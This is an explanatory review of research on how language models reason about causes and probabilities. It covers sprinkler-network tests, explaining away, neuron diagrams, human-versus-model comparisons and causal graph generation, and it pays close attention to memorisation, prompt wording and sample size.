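*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured the two separately by giving seven models problems with known probabilities. One rule it tested is the law of total probability. In the sprinkler example, this law makes the probability of wet grass an average of its probabilities with and without rain, weighted by the chances of rain and no rain. The models had to infer the variable that played the role of rain from records in the prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or two to three percentage points for a probability near one half.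 The gap in the first row of the invented table is 0.20.

Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent. The most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent models used 4,400 to 7,200. Nearly all the models passed simpler checks, including one on the adjustment formula for interventions.

### Asking models for probabilities

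Incoherence was more noticeable in earlier models. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) combined models' probability judgements into sums that should equal zero. For example, adding the probabilities of rain and of a running sprinkler, then subtracting the probabilities of "both" and "at least one", should give zero. The sums often differed from zero in systematic ways that resembled people's errors. The models' answers to repeated questions about the same event also varied in a human-like way, most widely for events of middling probability. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) shows both patterns for GPT-4.

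The same two researchers also looked for the assumptions that GPT-4 brings to a causal problem before it sees any data. Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used a small network with two causes of one effect. A background cause is always present, a second cause may or may not be, and either can produce the effect by itself. If their strengths are w₀ and w₁, the effect occurs with this probability when both are present:

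P(effect) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

Under this rule, called noisy-OR, each cause can fail independently, and the effect is absent only if both fail. If the sprinkler alone wets the grass with probability 0.9 and rain alone with probability 0.8, the probability of wet grass after both is 0.98, close to the 0.99 in Versions A and B.

GPT-4 received the number of DNA fragments that had switched on a gene, out of 16 exposed to a protein and 16 not exposed, and estimated the strengths of the protein and of background causes. A program then simulated new results from those estimates for GPT-4 to estimate from again, forming a chain of twelve rounds. In theory, if a learner combines evidence with prior beliefs by Bayes' rule, its estimates will drift towards those beliefs wherever the chain starts. Across 100 chains, GPT-4's estimates settled by the seventh round. Their distribution resembled the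 one from an earlier experiment with people, who tend to expect the protein to have a strong effect and have no firm view of the background causes.

The recovered prior predicted GPT-4's judgements on new data only slightly better than assuming all strengths equally likely, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85. When the second cause prevented the effect instead, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior's average error was slightly worse. The method also assumes that GPT-4 is approximately Bayesian. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge this assumption, and their earlier results on incoherence are a reason to doubt it.

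In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), Nafar, Venable and colleagues carried out the second step of the sprinkler procedure on a large scale. They took 80 published Bayesian networks from fields such as medicine and finance, gave models the graph and a description of each variable, and asked for the probabilities in the tables. With one prompt, they asked for a variable's whole distribution at once. With the other, they asked about each state separately and rescaled the answers to add up to 1. The second method worked better for most models, but because of the rescaling, the scores didn't reflect whether a model's original answers added up to 1.

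All the models without extended reasoning came closer to the published tables than a baseline that gave every state the same probability. GPT-4o did best overall. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. Nafar and colleagues also swapped the variable names at random, so that a question about smoking and lung cancer became one about construction time and lung cancer. The answers were then barely better than random numbers, so the models had evidently been using what they knew about the subject.

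These estimates are useful as a starting point when data are scarce. Nafar and colleagues treated a model's estimate q as if it came from α imaginary observations, then added the real ones. If an event occurs c times in n real observations, the combined estimate is (αq + c) / (α + n). Suppose a model estimates the probability of wet grass after rain at 0.8 and α is 10. If the grass is then wet on only one of three rainy days, the estimate falls to (8 + 1) / 13 ≈ 0.69. On the 80 networks, three data samples combined with GPT-4o's estimates gave better results than 30 samples alone, but with 10,000 samples the data gave better results without the model's estimates. The networks are public, so some of the tables may have been in the models' training text.

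Continuous variables need effect sizes instead of tables. In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked four models to write an equation for each variable in seven published graphs, given that variable's direct causes. They ran every test 25 times at the setting that should make replies least random, but the coefficients from the three larger models, including GPT-5.4, still varied between runs. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was more consistent but less accurate.

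Yamaoka and colleagues also added a false arrow to a graph of household spending, in four places. A model with good causal knowledge could give the false cause a coefficient near zero and leave the other coefficients unchanged. Estimates from three of the models moved further from the true coefficients, while GPT-5.4's moved closer every time. One graph is too little evidence to explain that exception, but the results show that the arrows in the prompt affect the estimates, sometimes in unexpected ways.

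### Trials with GPT-3

Other hand-written trials use questions about cause and effect that involve no numbers. Hobbhahn and Lieberum tested four sizes of GPT-3 on pairs of sentences such as "My car got dirty" and "I washed the car", asking which was the cause. To reduce the role of world knowledge, they added a toy problem in which a blue ball hits a red ball, the red ball hits a green ball, and the green ball falls into a hole. GPT-3 had to identify which ball started the chain, which came second or which fell in. Another version replaced the balls with nonsense words such as "schleep" and "blubb".

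Larger models did better, and so did models that first saw one or five solved examples. Questions about the middle of the chain were harder than questions about either end. Hobbhahn and Lieberum then described the collisions in a different order, which should make no difference to the answer. The largest model's accuracy on the toy problems dropped sharply without solved examples, but hardly changed when it first saw examples in the same new order.

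That recovery could still come from copying a pattern, such as always naming the second colour. To test this, Hobbhahn and Lieberum put the examples in one order and the question in the other. The largest model's accuracy fell by about 0.2, and in some cases five examples lowered it more than one did. This is good evidence that the model was copying a surface pattern from the examples. The researchers ran no statistical tests, described their interpretations as intuitive judgements, and expected later models to solve such tasks from the content.

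In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave the largest GPT-3 model twelve short problems from psychology. It answered six correctly and made typical human mistakes on the rest. In one of the causal problems, pills A and B are each lethal and pills C and D are harmless. A man takes B and C and dies. GPT-3 correctly answered whether he could still have died without taking B. But when Binz and Schulz replaced the pills with objects that switch on a machine, GPT-3 got some of the questions wrong and contradicted itself in its explanations.

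Binz and Schulz also adapted an experiment with people to test GPT-3 on seeing and doing. The prompt gave 20 observations of three substances, A, B and C, in wine casks, then described the causal structure. A was either a common cause of B and C or the middle of a chain, B → A → C. GPT-3 then predicted how many of 20 new casks would contain C if someone had found B in them, or had put it there.

When B and C have a common cause, finding B should change the prediction for C, but adding B by hand should not. In the chain, the two predictions should match. GPT-3's predictions for the common cause were mostly right, apart from one about casks without B. But it made exactly the same predictions for the chain, so its predictions did not depend on the stated graph. Binz and Schulz concluded that its success with the common cause was probably accidental. Without the chain, the test would have seemed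 to show that GPT-3 understood interventions.

### The philosophers' diagrams

Philosophers study causation with neuron diagrams, in which circles "fire" and either stimulate or block other circles. In a well-known example, C triggers D, which triggers E. A would trigger E through B as a backup, but C blocks B. When A and C both fire, so does E, and most people say that C is a cause of E and A is not. The obvious definition of a cause, as something without which the effect would not have happened, fails here because E would still have fired without C.

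Vervoort, Mizyakov and Ugleva (2026), in *A criterion for Artificial General Intelligence*, describe tests from 2023 in which they put such diagrams into words and asked ChatGPT whether the last event occurs and what causes it. ChatGPT named the right causes in one of 21 diagrams with GPT-3.5 and in 13 of 26 with GPT-4.

Some of GPT-4's errors came from misapplying a rule. In one diagram, E occurs unless F does. GPT-4 correctly worked out that F does not occur, then concluded that E does not occur either. An answer could also be marked correct despite faulty reasoning. On the backup diagram, GPT-4 stated that A prevents B, when C does, but its final answer named the right causes and counted as correct.

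Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on 25 diagrams with newer models:

| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023–24) | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

The GPT-4 row is not directly comparable with the others because the newer models had to give short answers and name only the earliest causes. Vervoort and Nikolaev suspect that this instruction may explain o3-mini's poor result.

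GPT-4 correctly predicted whether the last event would occur in 23 of the 25 diagrams, far more often than it named the right causes. The prediction follows from the stated rules, as a sprinkler calculation does, but philosophers disagree about what counts as a cause. The answer key combined intuitions from a standard book, the researchers' own judgement, and a definition they had developed from the same diagrams. The lower score may therefore reflect disagreement over the meaning of "cause" as much as GPT-4's ability to reason.

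The two papers differ on how hard the diagrams are for people. Vervoort, Mizyakov and Ugleva write that people normally do better than the models with little effort. Vervoort and Nikolaev, who had not run a large test with people, suspect that most people, and perhaps even philosophers, would struggle to match the models.

### The sprinkler graph under other names

*How do language models solve Bayesian network inference?*, a blog post from January 2026, describes a trial with seven reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The network has four binary variables, V0 to V3, and the prompt supplied every probability table. Arrows run from V0 to each of the other variables and from V1 to V3. Removing V2 leaves the graph of Version B, with V0 as rain, V1 as the sprinkler and V3 as wet grass.

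The question was how likely V3 is to be in its second state if V1 is in its first. Observing V1 in its first state raises the probability that V0 is in its first state from 0.507 to 0.82, since 0.5072 × 0.3110 = 0.1577, 0.4928 × 0.0704 = 0.0347, and 0.1577 / (0.1577 + 0.0347) ≈ 0.82. The answer is 0.82 × 0.9393 + 0.18 × 0.1110 ≈ 0.79, and V2 does not affect it.

All seven models got 0.79, both by reasoning in text and by writing a program. GPT-5.2 used roughly the method above, while the others wrote out the full formula and summed it. They used between about 7,600 and 39,000 tokens in the text version, partly because some checked their arithmetic repeatedly. Kimi K2 carried out a long division to more than 100 decimal places.

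A memorised sprinkler answer would not have helped the models here. The trial had only one question, and the models did not have to choose the graph or estimate a probability. But the trial makes it unlikely that a current model's mistakes on a network of this size come from arithmetic.

### What a handful of questions leaves open

Famous stories make poor tests because they are in the training text. Pearl's firing-squad trial had the same weakness. People keep retelling the sprinkler story. For example, *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets* (2026), a paper on mathematical logic, uses a version that includes the season and adds traffic jams. Renaming the variables is an easy precaution. A comment under the forum post *Bayesian networks aren't necessarily causal* keeps the numbers of a sprinkler network but replaces wet, sprinkler, slippery and rain with camping, swimming, s'mores and tired.

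The wording of a prompt can also be ambiguous. If it describes a garden and asks whether one thing affects another, it may be unclear whether the answer should include every possible link or only the likely ones. A model that mentions a gardener who watches the weather has added a causal link that the experimenter did not intend, but it hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

A wrong answer may also result from the prompt. GPT-3 did much better on the coloured balls after one solved example, which taught it no physics but showed the kind of answer expected. A fair trial should therefore try several wordings before attributing the error to the model. However, when Vervoort and Nikolaev reworded nine of their diagrams, they found only small changes in the answers of Gemini and o3-mini.

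Small samples limit what even a careful trial can show. If the 25 neuron diagrams were a random sample of such problems, GPT-4's 13 correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from about 33% to 70%. The difference between Gemini's 14 correct answers and DeepSeek's 10 could easily be due to chance.

In 2023 a hobby programmer proposed to address several of these faults by generating the problems automatically. The program draws a random causal graph of any size, describes it in plain English, and prints questions about what would happen if someone intervened on a variable, along with the correct answers. A model is very unlikely to have seen a large random graph before. The experimenter can also make the graphs bigger until the model fails, and ask enough questions to measure a success rate. At first the programmer still had to paste in the questions and check the replies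 by hand, but planned to automate both.

*Reasoning Core* (2025), a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks, includes one based on random Bayesian networks with variables called X00, X01 and so on. The model receives all the probabilities and must calculate the distribution of one variable given observations of others. Its score depends on how close its numbers are to the exact ones. This task tests only association, not interventions.

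## Models and people on the same two-cause problems

Vervoort and Nikolaev could only guess how well people would do on their neuron diagrams. But the psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann had published a human baseline in 2017 for problems with the sprinkler network's structure, two causes of one effect, using students' judgements. Hanna Dettki, a researcher at New York University, later turned their experiment into prompts for language models.

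### Eleven questions without numbers

The human baseline comes from 48 undergraduates at New York University, one of the groups in Rehder and Waldmann's first experiment. The students read stories about weather, the economy or society. In one story, high urbanization causes high socio-economic mobility, and so does low interest in religion. A sentence explained each link, for example that big cities offer many opportunities to improve financially and socially.

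Rehder and Waldmann chose these fields because they expected the students to know little about them. They also reversed some of the links, so other students read that high urbanization causes low mobility. Neither the field nor the direction significantly affected the answers, so the students were probably reasoning from the story rather than from what they already believed about cities.

After a test on the story, the students answered eleven questions in random order, with the causal graph still on screen. They gave each answer on a slider from 0 to 100 that started at 50. In terms of the garden example, three questions were about how likely wet grass was with neither cause, one cause or both. Two were about how likely rain was with the sprinkler on or off and no information about the grass. The other six were about how likely rain was when the grass was known to be wet or dry, with the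 sprinkler on, off or unmentioned.

The stories contained no probabilities, so these questions have no single correct answer. In Version A of the sprinkler network, the probability of rain given wet grass and a running sprinkler is 0.216 if it rains one day in five, but would be 0.52 if it rained one day in two. Students who answer 20 and 50 may therefore both be reasoning correctly from different assumptions about how often it rains.

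Researchers can check how one person's answers relate to each other. *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, a master's thesis (Dettki, 2025), treats the missing numbers as an advantage, because the answers then show which assumptions a person or a model makes.

### Measuring answers that have no key

Two of the measures are simple differences between answers. Call the causes C₁ and C₂ and the effect E. The amount of explaining away is the difference that C₂ makes to C₁ once the effect is known:

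EA = P(C₁ | E, C₂ absent) − P(C₁ | E, C₂ present)

The size of a Markov violation is the difference it makes when nothing is known about the effect:

MV = | P(C₁ | C₂ present) − P(C₁ | C₂ absent) |

Version A has an EA of 1 − 0.216 = 0.784 and an MV of 0. A reasoner who accepts the graph should have an MV of 0 whatever the probabilities are, but the correct EA depends on them. If each cause always works and nothing else produces the effect, EA equals 1 − P(C₁), which is 0.8 when the cause is present a fifth of the time and 0.5 when it is present half the time. Weaker causes, or other possible causes, make EA smaller.

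The third measure is a small Bayesian network fitted to all eleven answers. It uses the same noisy-OR rule as Zhu and Griffiths's gene problem, now with two stated causes as well as the background:

P(E | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that each cause produces the effect by itself. The leak, b, is the probability of the effect when both stated causes are absent, so it accounts for any causes the story leaves out. A program searches for the values of m₁, m₂, b and the causes' prior probability that bring the network's answers closest to the ones actually given.

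For the students, the thesis reports a leak of 0.239, a strength of 0.630 for both causes and a prior of 0.529. With one cause present, the probability of the effect is then 1 − 0.761 × 0.37 ≈ 0.718, and with both it is 1 − 0.761 × 0.37² ≈ 0.896. Bayes' rule gives the two probabilities needed for EA:

P(C₁ | E, C₂ present) = (0.529 × 0.896) / (0.529 × 0.896 + 0.471 × 0.718) ≈ 0.58

P(C₁ | E, C₂ absent) = (0.529 × 0.718) / (0.529 × 0.718 + 0.471 × 0.239) ≈ 0.77

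The students' network therefore has an EA of 0.19. The table compares it with the network fitted to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a leak of 0.002, strengths of 0.980 and a prior of 0.484.

| How likely is… | Students' network | Gemini 2.5 Pro's network |
|---|---|---|
| the effect, with neither cause | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| the effect, with one cause | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| the effect, with both causes | 0.90 | 1.00 |
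| one cause, whether the other is present or absent | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| one cause, given the effect and the other cause | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| one cause, given only the effect | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| one cause, given the effect without the other cause | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| one cause, given that the effect is absent | 0.29 | 0.02 |

The students' own answers differed from these network answers in two ways. Their measured explaining away (EA) was 0.099, about half of what their network implies. They also judged one cause more likely when the other was present, a Markov violation that no setting of this network can reproduce.

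### Four models in the first comparison

In a 2025 conference paper, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues put the questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each prompt contained the whole story and one question, to be answered with a number between 0 and 100. The models had no diagram or slider.

All four models rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present. GPT-3.5 got little else right, and it violated the Markov condition more than the students did. The other three treated the causes as independent, putting the chance of one cause at about 50 whether or not the other was present. The rank correlation between a model's answers and the students' was 0.76 for Gemini, 0.68 for Claude, 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for GPT-3.5.

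Dettki and colleagues split explaining away into two steps, and the results were mixed. Someone who knows only that the grass is wet should lower the probability of rain if told that the sprinkler was on, and raise it if told that the sprinkler was off. Gemini clearly made the first adjustment but barely made the second. GPT-4o made the second strongly and the first weakly. Claude also made the second strongly, but when told that one cause was present, it raised the probability of the other instead of lowering it. No model fully made both adjustments.

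Dettki and colleagues also fitted a psychological theory called the mutation sampler to find out why people's answers depart from the network's. According to this theory, people start by imagining a typical case, in which everything is present or everything is absent, and then sample other possibilities. If they stop early, the starting point still affects their answers, so they expect causes to occur together. The best-fitting number of samples averaged 3.7 for the students and between 26 and 44 for the models. After a penalty for the extra parameter, the theory fitted the answers of the students and GPT-3.5 better than the ordinary network did, but not those of the other three models.

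Dettki and colleagues had reached quite different conclusions in their first preprint. There, GPT-4o and Claude explained away and Gemini did not, and Gemini's correlation with the students was 0.37, the lowest of the four models. The example prompt in the preprint contrasts high urbanization with low urbanization, while the one in the final paper contrasts it with normal urbanization. "Low urbanization" might suggest a force pushing mobility down, whereas "normal urbanization" suggests only that a cause is missing. The preprint also calls the model "Gemini-Pro", without a version number. Either difference could have contributed to the reversal. Because the ranking of the models changed so much between drafts, it is weak evidence of their lasting abilities.

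### More than twenty models

The thesis extended the comparison to more than twenty models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest from August 2025. Two shorter papers report on the same eleven questions. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, December 2025) found that 27 of 30 models explained away, 24 of them more strongly than people. Eight showed Markov violations when they had to answer with only a number. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) also found that most models explain away more than people do and rarely treat one cause as affecting the other.

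The count overstates how many different models took part. Of the 29 model entries that the thesis tests for differences between stories, eleven are GPT-5 and its two smaller versions at different levels of reasoning effort.

EA is also more lenient than the measure in the four-model study, because it compares "other cause absent" directly with "other cause present", which adds the two steps together. A model that makes a large correct adjustment and a small wrong one, as Claude 3 Opus did, would pass. No model in the earlier study got both steps right, and the later result does not show that newer models do.

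The human baseline is nearly the same across the reports, at 0.099 in the thesis, 0.09 in the December paper and about 0.1 in the 2026 paper. Readers who try to reproduce it may get a smaller number, because one formula in the thesis defines explaining away as only the first step, P(C₁ | E) − P(C₁ | E, C₂ present), while the charts use the full difference. For the students' fitted network, the first step would be 0.07 and the full difference 0.19.

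In the December paper, the networks fitted to models with strong explaining away and no Markov violation have leaks of at most 0.1 and causal strengths between 0.75 and 0.99. Those fitted to models that explain away weakly or violate independence have leaks between 0.15 and 0.62 and mostly lower strengths. In one extreme case, the network for the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a leak of 0.54 and strengths of 0.41, as if causes the story left out mattered more than the ones it stated.

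### Random names, irrelevant text and written reasoning

The larger studies also changed the prompts in three ways. Some prompts replaced the variable names with random ten-character strings, so that "high u8jzPde0Ig" caused "weak epfJBd0Kh8". Some added irrelevant text, either Latin filler or a sentence from another story. A weather prompt, for example, might contain an explanation of how ozone lowers humidity, followed by a statement that low interest rates make people less worried about retirement. The third change was to ask for a chain of thought, meaning written reasoning before the answer. Combining the three changes gives eight conditions.

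One way to compare the conditions is to fit the network to the answers to ten of the eleven questions, use it to predict the remaining answer, and repeat this for each question. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average answer. It measures whether a model applies one set of assumptions throughout, so a model can score well even if its assumptions are unusual. The table gives some of the thesis's results.

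| | Original story, direct answer | Random names, direct answer | Irrelevant text, direct answer | Original story, chain of thought | Irrelevant text, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.960 | 0.896 | 0.849 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| GPT-4 | 0.632 | 0.929 | 0.390 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.694 | 0.365 | 0.628 | 0.805 | 0.699 |
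| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.277 | 0.585 | 0.313 | 0.973 | 0.952 |
| Students | 0.937 | – | – | – | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on this score and the others barely changed across the eight conditions. Flash-Lite's rank correlation with the students rose from 0.34 to 0.85 when it wrote out a chain of thought before answering, which is as high as any model got with direct answers.

Random names made Claude 3.5 Haiku less consistent and GPT-4 much more consistent. With the original stories, the network fitted to GPT-4's answers gave one cause a strength of 0.13 and the other 0.90, although the stories treat the two causes alike. With random names, both strengths were 0.81. The words in the stories may have been interfering with GPT-4's use of the stated structure, but the network predicts GPT-4's answers so poorly that it is weak evidence of how.

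Irrelevant text did more harm overall than random names, but a chain of thought largely undid the harm. No one has tested people with either, so the studies cannot show whether models are more or less distractible than students.

The thesis concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash perform genuine causal computations on these tasks. The random names rule out recall of facts about cities or humidity, but every story has the same graph. A model could have learned from its training text how to handle "two causes, one effect" without being able to read any other graph. In the wine-cask trial by Binz and Schulz, GPT-3 looked competent on a common cause, but it gave the same predictions for a chain. The equivalent check here would be to add an arrow between the causes, as in Version B, and see whether the model stops treating them as independent. The thesis also acknowledges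 that companies may have trained some models on problems with nonsense variables.

### Whether unmentioned causes count

Dettki and colleagues describe people as reading the stories in a more "open-world" way. An open-world reader who is told that rain and sprinklers wet the grass still allows for dew or a burst pipe, while a closed-world reader considers only the listed causes. In the fitted networks, the chance of the effect without either cause was 0.24 for the students and near zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

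The 2026 paper warns that such strict rule-following could fail in real settings, where the list of causes is never complete. A reader who assumes that rain and the sprinkler are the only possible causes of wet grass will be certain that it rained if the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off. A medical model that reasoned this way about a symptom with two listed causes would rule out one and treat the other as certain.

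The prompts state that each cause can bring about the effect independently, but not whether there are other causes. A model may reasonably have treated the prompt as a textbook exercise, where there are usually no causes beyond those listed. Dettki and colleagues accept that the omission may have affected people and models differently and could explain part of the gap between them.

The fitted networks give a rough estimate of how large that part is. Gemini 2.5 Pro's network has an EA of 0.51. Raising its leak alone to the students' 0.239 reduces the EA to 0.31, and also giving it the students' weaker causes and their prior reduces it to 0.19. The students' measured EA was 0.10. So about three quarters of the gap between 0.51 and 0.10 comes from different assumptions about details the story didn't specify, and neither set of assumptions is a mistake. The estimate is rough because the leak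 was fitted to the same answers that show the weak explaining away, and because the students used a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle.

Neither explanation accounts for the Markov violations. Changing the leak in the noisy-OR network does not change the probability of one cause given the other. A slider that compresses all answers towards 50 would shrink a difference between two answers but could not create one.

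An unmentioned factor behind both causes could make them correlated. The instruction that each cause acts "independently" concerns how it produces the effect, and doesn't quite mean that the two occur independently. A student might suspect, for instance, that urban societies tend to be irreligious. But Rehder and Waldmann reversed the directions for some students, so suspicions about particular variables should roughly cancel out. The students therefore seem to have a general expectation that causes go together, which most of the models' answers do not reflect.

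The models' closed-world reading also appears to depend on whether they answer directly or with a chain of thought. The thesis reports both fits, on the original stories, for 14 models and settings whose direct answers implied a leak below 0.15. The leak was higher with a chain of thought in all 14. For GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, the leak rose from 0.03 to 0.19 and the strengths fell from 0.88 to 0.64, which brought them close to the students' values. Some of this may be noise, because a leak near zero has little room to fall, but a change as large as GPT-5's suggests that the model can adopt either reading.

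Dettki proposes analysing the written explanations, which might show whether the models took other causes into account. A more direct test would give people and models two versions of the story, one stating that nothing else produces the effect and one stating that other things sometimes do. If the models' leaks changed to match the version they were given, the warning about strict rule-following would be much weaker.

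### Chains and common causes

Models that avoid people's errors with two causes of one effect may still make the same errors as people about other causal graphs. In *Chain Versus Common Cause*, Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues studied how people and models judge the strength of a single causal link when it belongs to different structures.

One group of participants read about a causal chain, for example that high interest rates lead to more loan defaults, which lead to more inflation. A second group read about a common cause, with loan defaults leading to both high interest rates and inflation. A third read only that loan defaults lead to inflation. Everyone then rated how likely it was that more loan defaults lead to more inflation. If that link is the same in all three cases, the groups should give the same ratings.

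The 323 participants rated the link about 9 points higher out of 100 in a chain than under a common cause, and about 7 points higher than when it stood alone. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that people see the middle of a chain as a mechanism and trust it more. Both differences were statistically significant, but the Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference, were 0.71 and 0.86, slightly in favour of no difference. The researchers also had not included the mechanism explanation in the predictions they registered in advance.

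Keshmirian and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Luminous Supreme Control, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. They asked them 100 times at each of 21 levels of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The models' average rating of the link was 67.6 in a chain, 64.9 under a common cause and 55.1 alone. The researchers conclude that people do not learn this bias only by acting on the world, since models trained on text have it too.

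The models resembled people only partially. They also rated the link almost 10 points higher under a common cause than when it stood alone, while people's ratings did not differ significantly. The models may have given higher ratings to longer stories.

The models' preference for chains also depended on temperature. GPT-4 showed no such preference at temperature zero, and the models' preference most closely resembled people's between 1.0 and 1.9. Dettki and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so their finding that models mostly avoid human biases applies to the models' most probable answers. At higher temperatures, the same models might give a wider, more human-like range of answers.

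## Recalling known causal links

Keshmirian and colleagues told their participants and models which variable caused which. In a real project, an analyst usually has to work that out first. One way is to give a language model the names of the variables, without any data, and ask which causes which. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues call this knowledge-based causal graph generation. They contrast it with causal discovery, in which a program searches for a graph that fits a table of observations.

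### Names or data

Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Large Language Models are Effective Priors for Causal Graph Discovery*, demonstrate their method on rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Their prompt offers three options: (A) rain causes the wet grass, (B) the wet grass causes the rain, or (C) there is no causal relationship. The model answers with a letter, and a program records the probability the model gives each option. Repeating this for every pair of variables produces a graph. Rain and wet grass are an easy pair because the training text contains many descriptions of rain making things wet.

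A discovery program has only columns of zeros and ones. The PC algorithm, a standard method, would handle a long run of records from Version A like this:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove a link if its two variables are independent, either outright or once other variables are known. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, so their link goes.
3. Look for common effects. Rain and the sprinkler were independent without any information about the grass, so wet grass cannot be their common cause or the middle of a chain. Both remaining arrows must point to it.

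This recovers Version A exactly. In Version B every pair stays dependent whatever else is known, so the algorithm keeps all three links and cannot direct any of them. Given only rain and wet grass, it cannot direct the link between them either. Some programs choose a direction for a single pair, but they need extra assumptions, such as about the shape of the random noise.

Rain and the sprinkler are the opposite case, because whether one affects the other depends on the garden. You can't tell from the names whether this sprinkler runs on a timer. You probably could from a few months of records, because the sprinkler in Version B hardly ever runs on rainy days.

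### Cause and effect in pairs

The usual test of whether a method can tell which of two variables causes the other is the Tübingen collection, which has 108 pairs, such as altitude and temperature, with measurements for each. Kıcıman and colleagues cite programs that work from the measurements, the best of which got 83% of the directions right. For their own test, they gave a series of OpenAI models only the names of the variables.

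They first asked two questions per pair, whether changing A would change B and whether changing B would change A. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 81%, while most of the older models scored 50%, the same as guessing. Describing GPT-3.5 Turbo in the prompt as a helpful assistant for causal reasoning raised its score to 86%. Asking a single question instead, about which direction was more likely, and having the model reason step by step raised it to 89%. The table gives results for that last prompt.

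| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of 108 Tübingen pairs | 89% | 96% | 83% (best program using data) |
| Direction of 67 pairs from newer books | 80.3% | 98.5% | 50% (guessing) |
| Direction of 475 links in a graph of nerve pain | 85.5% | 96.2% | 50% (guessing) |

These scores are now history. The first version of the paper appeared in 2023, and both models are several generations old.

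GPT-3.5 made 12 mistakes on the Tübingen pairs, one of them strange. When asked about the age and length of an abalone, a kind of sea snail, it answered that abalones get longer as they age. But when asked about age and diameter, it answered that growth depends mainly on water temperature, food and water quality, so ageing would hardly change the diameter. It concluded that changing an abalone's diameter was more likely to change its age.

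The fact that animals grow answers both questions, and a person who used it for length would also use it for diameter. GPT-3.5 evidently did not apply it consistently, so its sensible explanation for length is poor evidence of how it reached that answer. In another case, GPT-3.5 gave an explanation that supported one option but chose the other. GPT-4 identified the contradiction when asked to check.

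### From pairs to whole graphs

The direction test assumes that a link exists. To build a graph, a model also has to recognise which pairs of variables have no arrow between them, and this turned out to be much harder.

Researchers usually score this with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of true arrows that the model proposes). If the true graph is Version A and a model proposes Version B, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.8.

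Kıcıman and colleagues took 100 pairs from the nerve-pain graph, half of them linked, and added "no causal relationship" as a third option. GPT-4 had given the correct direction for 96% of the known links, but in this test it found 58% of the true links, and about a quarter of the arrows it proposed were wrong. Its F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.33 for random answers. In an earlier study that used a simpler true-or-false prompt, ChatGPT scored only 0.21 on the same pairs.

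They also tested GPT-4 on a graph of Arctic sea ice with 12 variables and 48 arrows. It proposed 46 arrows, of which 29 were right. The score was the number of wrong or missing arrows divided by the 144 possible ones. The paper gives GPT-4 a score of 0.22, although 29 correct arrows would make it 0.25. The programs that used data scored between 0.32 and 0.35. An empty graph would have scored 0.33, so those programs were easy to beat.

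### Tests for memorised answers

Kıcıman and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the Tübingen file by giving them the start of a row and asking for the rest, the name of the source dataset and the causal direction. GPT-4 completed a quarter of the rows without error and GPT-3.5 about a fifth, so the file was almost certainly in their training text.

GPT-4's accuracy of 96% is far above 25%, but this gap does not measure reasoning. A model could remember which variable in a pair is the cause and forget which dataset the pair came from. It could also have learned from any geography book that altitude affects temperature.

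The 67 newer pairs come from books published after the models' training data ended, so the models cannot have memorised those books. But the causal links themselves may still have been common knowledge. One pair, battery capacity and ambient temperature, comes from a 2022 book on battery management, but people knew long before then that batteries lose capacity in the cold. GPT-4's score of 98.5% therefore shows only that it did not depend on a famous list of pairs.

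The problem is worse for textbook networks, because there are few of them and they are often reprinted. Zečević and colleagues asked models about every pair of variables in six known graphs. Their causal-parrots conjecture predicts that models do well on familiar facts. Two of the graphs, "cancer" and "earthquake", come from a 2010 textbook by Kevin Korb and Ann Nicholson. In the earthquake network, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and John and Mary may phone when they hear it. The burglary, the earthquake and the alarm have the same structure as the sprinkler network.

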